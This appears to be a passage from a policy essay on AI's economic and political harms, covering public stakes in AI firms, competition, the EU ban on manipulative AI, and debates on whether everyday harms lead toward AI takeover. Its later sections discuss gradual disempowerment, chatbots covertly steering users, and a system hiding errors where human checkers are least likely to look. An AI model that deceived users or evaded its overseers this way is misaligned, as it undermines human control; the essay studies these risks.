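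Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, often between $1,000 and $2,000. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that the payments didn't reduce employment overall, though more people worked part-time. This is good evidence that a government can share a windfall without causing people to stop working. But Alaska started with income from oil it already owned, while Sanders would have to take stock from current shareholders, including pension savers. Investors might also doubt that a "one-time" tax would be the only one, and put less money into new AI companies.

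Smaller versions have some unexpected supporters. President Trump has said that the public could become a partner in AI companies, and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but that no legal mechanism existed for Trump's idea. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, described a possible gift of stock to the government. If OpenAI were worth $850 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $125 per American, and spending 5% of the stake each year would give each person about $6 a year.

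A stake that small would do little for household incomes, but it could change how the government behaves. An official who enforces a rule against manipulative advertising would reduce the value of the government's shares. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want public investment partly as insurance against regulation. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Sanders's voting shares would give the public more power over the companies than a gift of stock would, but they would also give the government more reason to protect the companies' profits.

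Taxes could raise money for the public with a less direct form of this conflict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that long-term income support would probably be necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. According to Roll Call, he suggested paying for it by taxing relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains.

### More competition

Acemoglu doubts that competition is enough to prevent these harms, because rivals may copy whatever holds people's attention or cuts wages. In September 2025, an American judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its AI app, Gemini. The ruling makes it easier for other chatbots to reach users, but doesn't stop any of them from steering their users.

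The case for competition is stronger where the harm is a high price. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, used a model to show how a dominant AI company could cause "double harm" to displaced workers. Suppose AI becomes cheap enough to replace a claims clerk, who takes a worse-paid job. The AI company then raises its price, so insurance and other things made with AI cost more, and her lower wage buys less. The company can keep raising the price until firms would rather hire people again.

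Capping only the price per use might not help. If a company charges $1,000 for access plus $2 per use, and a regulator limits the charge per use to $1, the company can raise the access fee. Athey and Scott Morton therefore favor regulating both fees, together with policies that help displaced workers find other work.

How much market power AI creates is uncertain. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found that firms adopting older, non-generative AI didn't gain significantly more market power. Sales tended to be more concentrated in industries where a few firms did most of the AI innovation, but this is a correlation, and large firms may just be able to afford more research. The OECD also found that generative AI offers opportunities to smaller firms and advantages to firms with stronger existing capabilities.

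Competition can also reduce one harm while making another worse. Lehr and Restrepo found that concerns about workers become more serious when more companies supply AI, because lower prices encourage more replacement. In the earlier example, an hour of AI work was priced at $20 and cost $10 to supply. If competition cut the price to $10, customers would gain, but a worker charging $18 an hour could no longer compete. A government that broke up the AI industry would therefore have more reason to tax automation or support displaced workers.

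### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An authority doesn't have to prove that the company intended any harm, which matters for companion apps whose characters may have learned to be clingy from romance novels. But it must establish each element in the table, which applies the ban to two of the experiments on steering.

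| What the authority must establish | Chatbot that secretly promotes books | Companion app that pressures users to stay |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Yes, because it hides its purpose | Probably, though users can see the pressure |
| Serious impairment of the person's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, since few people notice the bias | Doubtful for most users |
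| A decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made | Yes, for many buyers | Yes, to stay a little longer |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Very unlikely for a cheap book | Unlikely for 80 seconds; possible for a dependent user |

The requirement of significant harm excludes most everyday steering. If a chatbot costs each of ten million shoppers €5, together they lose €50 million, but no individual loses much. The ban also covers significant harm to a group, so a lawyer could argue that the total loss counts. A second part of Article 5 protects people from systems that exploit them because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It would apply more clearly to a companion app that targets lonely teenagers than to one that annoys adults, but it also requires significant harm.

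The ban doesn't stop companies from charging each customer the most he or she will pay, as the coffee roaster in Acemoglu's model did, unless they do it through manipulation. It also doesn't cover ordinary lawful advertising. A slanted chatbot that changed 60,000 votes might be hard to punish, because the Act's preamble describes significant harm mainly in terms of health and money.

There is no well-known case of a regulator fining a company for manipulation under Article 5. The threat of a fine may have deterred some companies, but without cases or a comparison group we can't tell.

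The book experiment suggests a more practical rule, which is to ban secret or one-sided sales instructions in general assistants. Such a ban could do much more good than required labels, because labels and a warning did little to reduce steering in the experiment, while chatbots with no instruction to persuade hardly steered people at all. Inspectors would need access to the instructions, since most users can tell little from the conversations alone. They would also have to run their own tests, because companies could train a preference into a model without writing it down.

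### Tools that make people do the work

Of these remedies, design has the best measured evidence. The guided tutor avoided the harm to exam scores that the plain chatbot caused, and schools can adopt something similar without a new law. In July 2025, OpenAI added a "study mode" to ChatGPT that asks questions and gives hints, but students can turn it off.

That is a problem for anyone who sells such a tool directly to students. If a plain chatbot finishes the homework in ten minutes and a guided tutor takes forty, many students will choose the chatbot the night before a deadline. They notice the lost half hour that night, while any benefit appears only in an exam weeks later. A company that removed the off switch might lose students to a rival. Chiang's doubt that customers would choose a kinder AI therefore applies to users as well as employers.

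Schools are more promising buyers, because they care about exam results and can decide how students work in class. They can't control what students use at home, but supervised exams give students a reason to learn. Employers have a weaker incentive, because a firm that gives trainees slower tools pays for the delay and may lose them to another firm once they are skilled. Professional bodies could spread the cost more fairly among firms by requiring every trainee to do some work without AI. But these workplace ideas are mostly untested, and the tutor trial measured results in only one course rather than over a career.

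### After the 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which makes some of the legal remedies more likely. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects more oversight from 2027, when Democrats will control the committees and can issue subpoenas. Congress could use subpoenas, which don't require President Trump's signature, to obtain evidence that outsiders lack, such as companies' data on how they set individual prices or their instructions to shopping chatbots.

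New laws are harder to enact because Trump can veto them (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to get most bills past a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans.

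Hashim nevertheless expects Congress to pass a strong AI bill in the first few months of 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it. His reasons are that Republicans will be readier to defy the president, that companies will soften their opposition, and that the AI industry's campaign groups did badly in the election. This is one commentator's forecast, made before all the votes were counted. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, is more wary, warning that both parties have long given in to the technology industry, which has money, access and a ready argument that regulation will hurt the economy. The loop that Acemoglu and other critics fear would run in much this way, though the industry's losses in November suggest that its spending doesn't always work.

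Even a strong bill might do little about everyday harms. The bill Hashim expects would set safety standards for the most powerful models and require developers to test them and get approval before release. It could stop a dangerous model, but a model that passed every safety test could still replace a clerk, do a student's homework or recommend the wrong face cream. He also mentions strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless. That might help someone seriously injured by a companion app, but it is hard to imagine a court awarding damages for a skill that a trainee never learned.

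## Whether everyday harms compete with takeover or lead towards it

Some critics argue that talk of takeover distracts people from harms already happening, and that this benefits AI companies. They would not be surprised if Congress dealt with dangerous models before everyday harms. Other researchers think everyday harms could gradually make people lose control of their economies and governments. If they are right, preventing those harms would also help prevent a takeover.

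### The claim that takeover is a distraction

O'Sullivan makes a forceful version of the first argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema. He points out that the loudest warnings about superintelligence come from people racing to build it, and thinks the warnings help them. An executive who says AI could destroy humanity can present his company as the only one responsible enough to develop it. That helps justify enormous investment and makes ordinary regulation look trivial. Meanwhile, software in Amazon's warehouses plans workers' routes and monitors their bathroom breaks, but public debate focuses on whether AI will abolish work.

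O'Sullivan finds the same emphasis in policy. President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned labor and discrimination but put its strictest duties on the developers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce that focused on extreme risks. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation, have paid for research on the dangers of superintelligence.

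These examples show that governments and donors take superintelligence seriously, but not that workers would otherwise have received more protection. Biden's order also imposed duties on the same companies that supposedly gain from the warnings. Even if those companies do gain, the danger could still be real.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the argument into parts and found little support for most of them. They think ChatGPT explains the investment boom better than talk of extinction does. They also note that tobacco and energy executives have typically played down the risks of their products when trying to influence policy. The team was not neutral, since one member works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. But anyone can check the paper's main political example, which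 is that California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from AI in 2024 and signed several bills about current problems such as deepfakes.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings about human extinction make people worry less about present harms. The three online experiments, run in 2024, included 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same. The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed people's ratings.

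| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The researchers tested 69 hypotheses, so a few results would probably have looked significant by luck. After they corrected for this, both increases in the first row and the 0.18 in the second were still significant. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. People in that experiment also thought immediate harms were likelier than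 existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that reading a few frightening headlines doesn't make people worry less about other harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because the control group had presumably seen many such headlines before the experiment. If earlier coverage had already made everyone a little less concerned about present harms, the experiment could not have detected it.

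The experiments also can't show how institutions divide their time and money. A person can rate two dangers 9 out of 10, but a committee that holds ten hearings a year and devotes four to rogue AI has only six left for everything else. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far when it treats the result as refuting the whole claim. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), more carefully treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

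### News coverage, lawmakers' time and money

The limited evidence on institutions mostly counts against the distraction claim. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that societal risks made up 50.9% of North American news coverage of AI's dangers, while existential risks made up 6.7%. The share for existential risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at only 9%.

American state lawmakers have paid takeover even less attention. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the 18 reports that state AI committees had published. None of them mentioned the risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, although 48% of the research papers used for comparison did. Eleven reports discussed discrimination, and eight discussed inequality or declining job quality.

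Lawmakers don't spend much time on everyday harms either. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, less than 1% of speeches were about AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% involved investing in AI or promoting its use, 21.8% involved regulating or restricting it, and only 2.3% involved compensating workers. The study did not count speeches about takeover, so it can't show whether discussing takeover takes time away from discussing jobs. But the state committees also discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and 11 of the 18 wanted to use it for economic growth. If something is crowding out everyday harms in legislatures, it is more likely to be hope of growth than fear of takeover.

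The claim fits donations better. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million to address existential risk from AI. That is probably far more than any group concerned with AI and wages has received. But a donor who fears extinction might not otherwise have given the money to a labor union.

Companies' influence is harder to measure. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines who testified at six US Senate hearings on AI and which ideas dominated the discussion. Research like this can detect industry influence, but showing that this influence distracted the senators would require knowing what they would have discussed without it.

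Talk of extinction would be a poor way for companies to distract the public, if they wanted to. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built around existential risk have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. People who fear takeover therefore have a practical reason to draw attention to everyday harms.

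Much of this evidence predates the break-ins by AI agents and the shorter forecasts of 2026. If Congress has time for only one large AI bill in 2027 and that bill addresses dangerous models, the distraction claim will be more accurate than it has been so far.

### "Gradual Disempowerment"

The second argument also starts from everyday harms, but ends with people losing control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set it out in six steps:

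1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
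5. Problems in one system spread to the others, as when a company uses its profits to buy political influence.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

A government has much less financial reason to educate its citizens if most of its revenue comes from AI companies. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, of which $75 billion comes from people's work and spending. If it neglects its schools and people's earnings and spending eventually fall by a fifth, it loses $15 billion, or 15% of its revenue. Now suppose its revenue doubles to $200 billion, with AI companies paying $180 billion and people only $20 billion. The same neglect costs it $4 billion, or 2% of its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can afford to ignore their citizens.

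Governments also need people to enforce their orders. A president who tells soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, which would not be a problem with obedient autonomous weapons. In culture, harmful ideas have had a limit, because a movement that ruins its followers tends to run out of them. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without human followers. This part of the argument is much more speculative than the part about taxes.

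All of this could happen even if no AI sought power and each system did what its owner asked, like the one that cut the wage bill in Chiang's supermarket. The pressure comes from competition. If one bank has a person approve every loan and its rival lets AI decide in seconds, customers may go to the rival. People might not object at first, because they could be richer than ever while their influence shrank.

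This process could stop short of takeover, though. If workers lose their influence and a few owners still tell the AI what to do, the result is concentrated human power, which is what Chiang and Acemoglu feared. It becomes takeover only if the owners lose control too. Kulveit and colleagues think they might, because AI would make too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to supervise. That is plausible for a bank's loans, but less so for the few decisions a billionaire cares about most.

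### Workers' leverage

Acemoglu had argued in *Harms of AI* that automation weakens workers politically, because employers and governments have less reason to make concessions to people whose work they don't need. His recent book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, adds a different explanation. According to Lichtenberg, Acemoglu calls shared prosperity the main promise that held liberal democracies together, and thinks that promise was no longer kept in the postindustrial economy. Voters then give up on the system because it has stopped delivering prosperity, which differs from the account in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where the system no longer depends on them.

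This difference affects the remedies. Acemoglu wants AI that makes workers more effective, along with a stronger safety net and more redistribution. Such AI would keep employers and governments dependent on people. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can shift the problem from the economy to the state. Someone who lives on government payments has little to withhold if the government treats her badly. A yearly $1,000 from Sanders's proposed fund would replace some lost income without restoring bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues still favor taxing AI revenue, but they expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

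One objection is that people would keep their votes. Unlike British workers in 1820, most workers today already have the vote, and if a majority lost their jobs, they could elect a government that promised to support them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even to interpret the law. They may be right, but politicians already depend on lawyers and lobbyists for much of this, and voters can still remove those politicians from office.

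Democracies also look after many people who don't work. Retired people can't strike, yet governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care, and politicians compete for their votes. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and gas and is still a democracy. Neither case is a full test, because retired people live among workers who expect to retire, and Norway still needs its workers. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that established democratic institutions can survive a windfall. The danger may be greater in countries where those institutions are already weak.

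### Lost skill and the supervision of AI

Everyday harms could also make takeover more likely by leaving people less able to supervise AI. Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous system, such as refusing to build it, keeping it away from weapons or switching it off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI was trying to wipe them out and would turn off the computers. People can only stop a system if they can recognize that something is wrong and the AI can't talk them out of acting.

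Some of the evidence on skill and persuasion suggests that everyday harms could weaken human oversight of AI. In Anthropic's trial, programmers who had learned with AI did especially badly on questions about finding errors. Most people who used a chatbot to choose a book failed to notice when it steered them. Suppose an AI makes 100 serious mistakes a year and the engineer who checks its work catches 80. If she gets out of practice and catches only 60, the number she misses doubles from 20 to 40. A better AI that made only 50 mistakes would bring that number back to 20 if she still caught 60% of them. But this works only if the mistakes are accidental, because a system that was hiding something could put it where she was least likely to look.

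The state committees that Migineishvili and colleagues studied often recommended keeping a human involved in important decisions, but only five of the 18 reports mentioned that people might rely on AI too much. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the supply of qualified people could shrink even before AI can do their jobs. A student who expects AI to read X-rays in ten years has little reason to spend those years learning how, and a hospital has little reason to train her.

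This concern is reasonable, but researchers haven't tested it directly. A quiz on a programming library is very different from an investigation of a rogue agent, and the specialists who supervise the most powerful models may stay in practice. They can also use other AI systems to check the work, but that helps only if the people in charge can tell whether those systems are reliable.

### Resistance and timing

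Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback in its scenario only makes matters worse, whereas people who see a threat usually organize against it, as Hollywood writers did on a small scale when they went on strike. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumor can cause a run on a healthy bank.

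This is a good objection to treating the slide as inevitable, but Jedlička gives only reasons to expect resistance, without evidence that it would succeed. A country that restricted AI might fall behind its rivals and come under pressure to lift the restrictions, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think the remedies would need international coordination. They also concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

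Replacing most workers, soldiers and officials would presumably take many years, while Lifland and colleagues expect AI that surpasses the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right and developers fail to control this AI, a sudden takeover could come long before the gradual one, and protecting wages and skills would do little to prevent it.

Most steps in the gradual argument remain untested, because AI has not yet replaced enough people. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. Legal complexity is a poor measure, since tax codes were hard to understand long before AI. A more direct test would be whether governments that get a growing share of their revenue from AI companies begin to spend less on educating their citizens.
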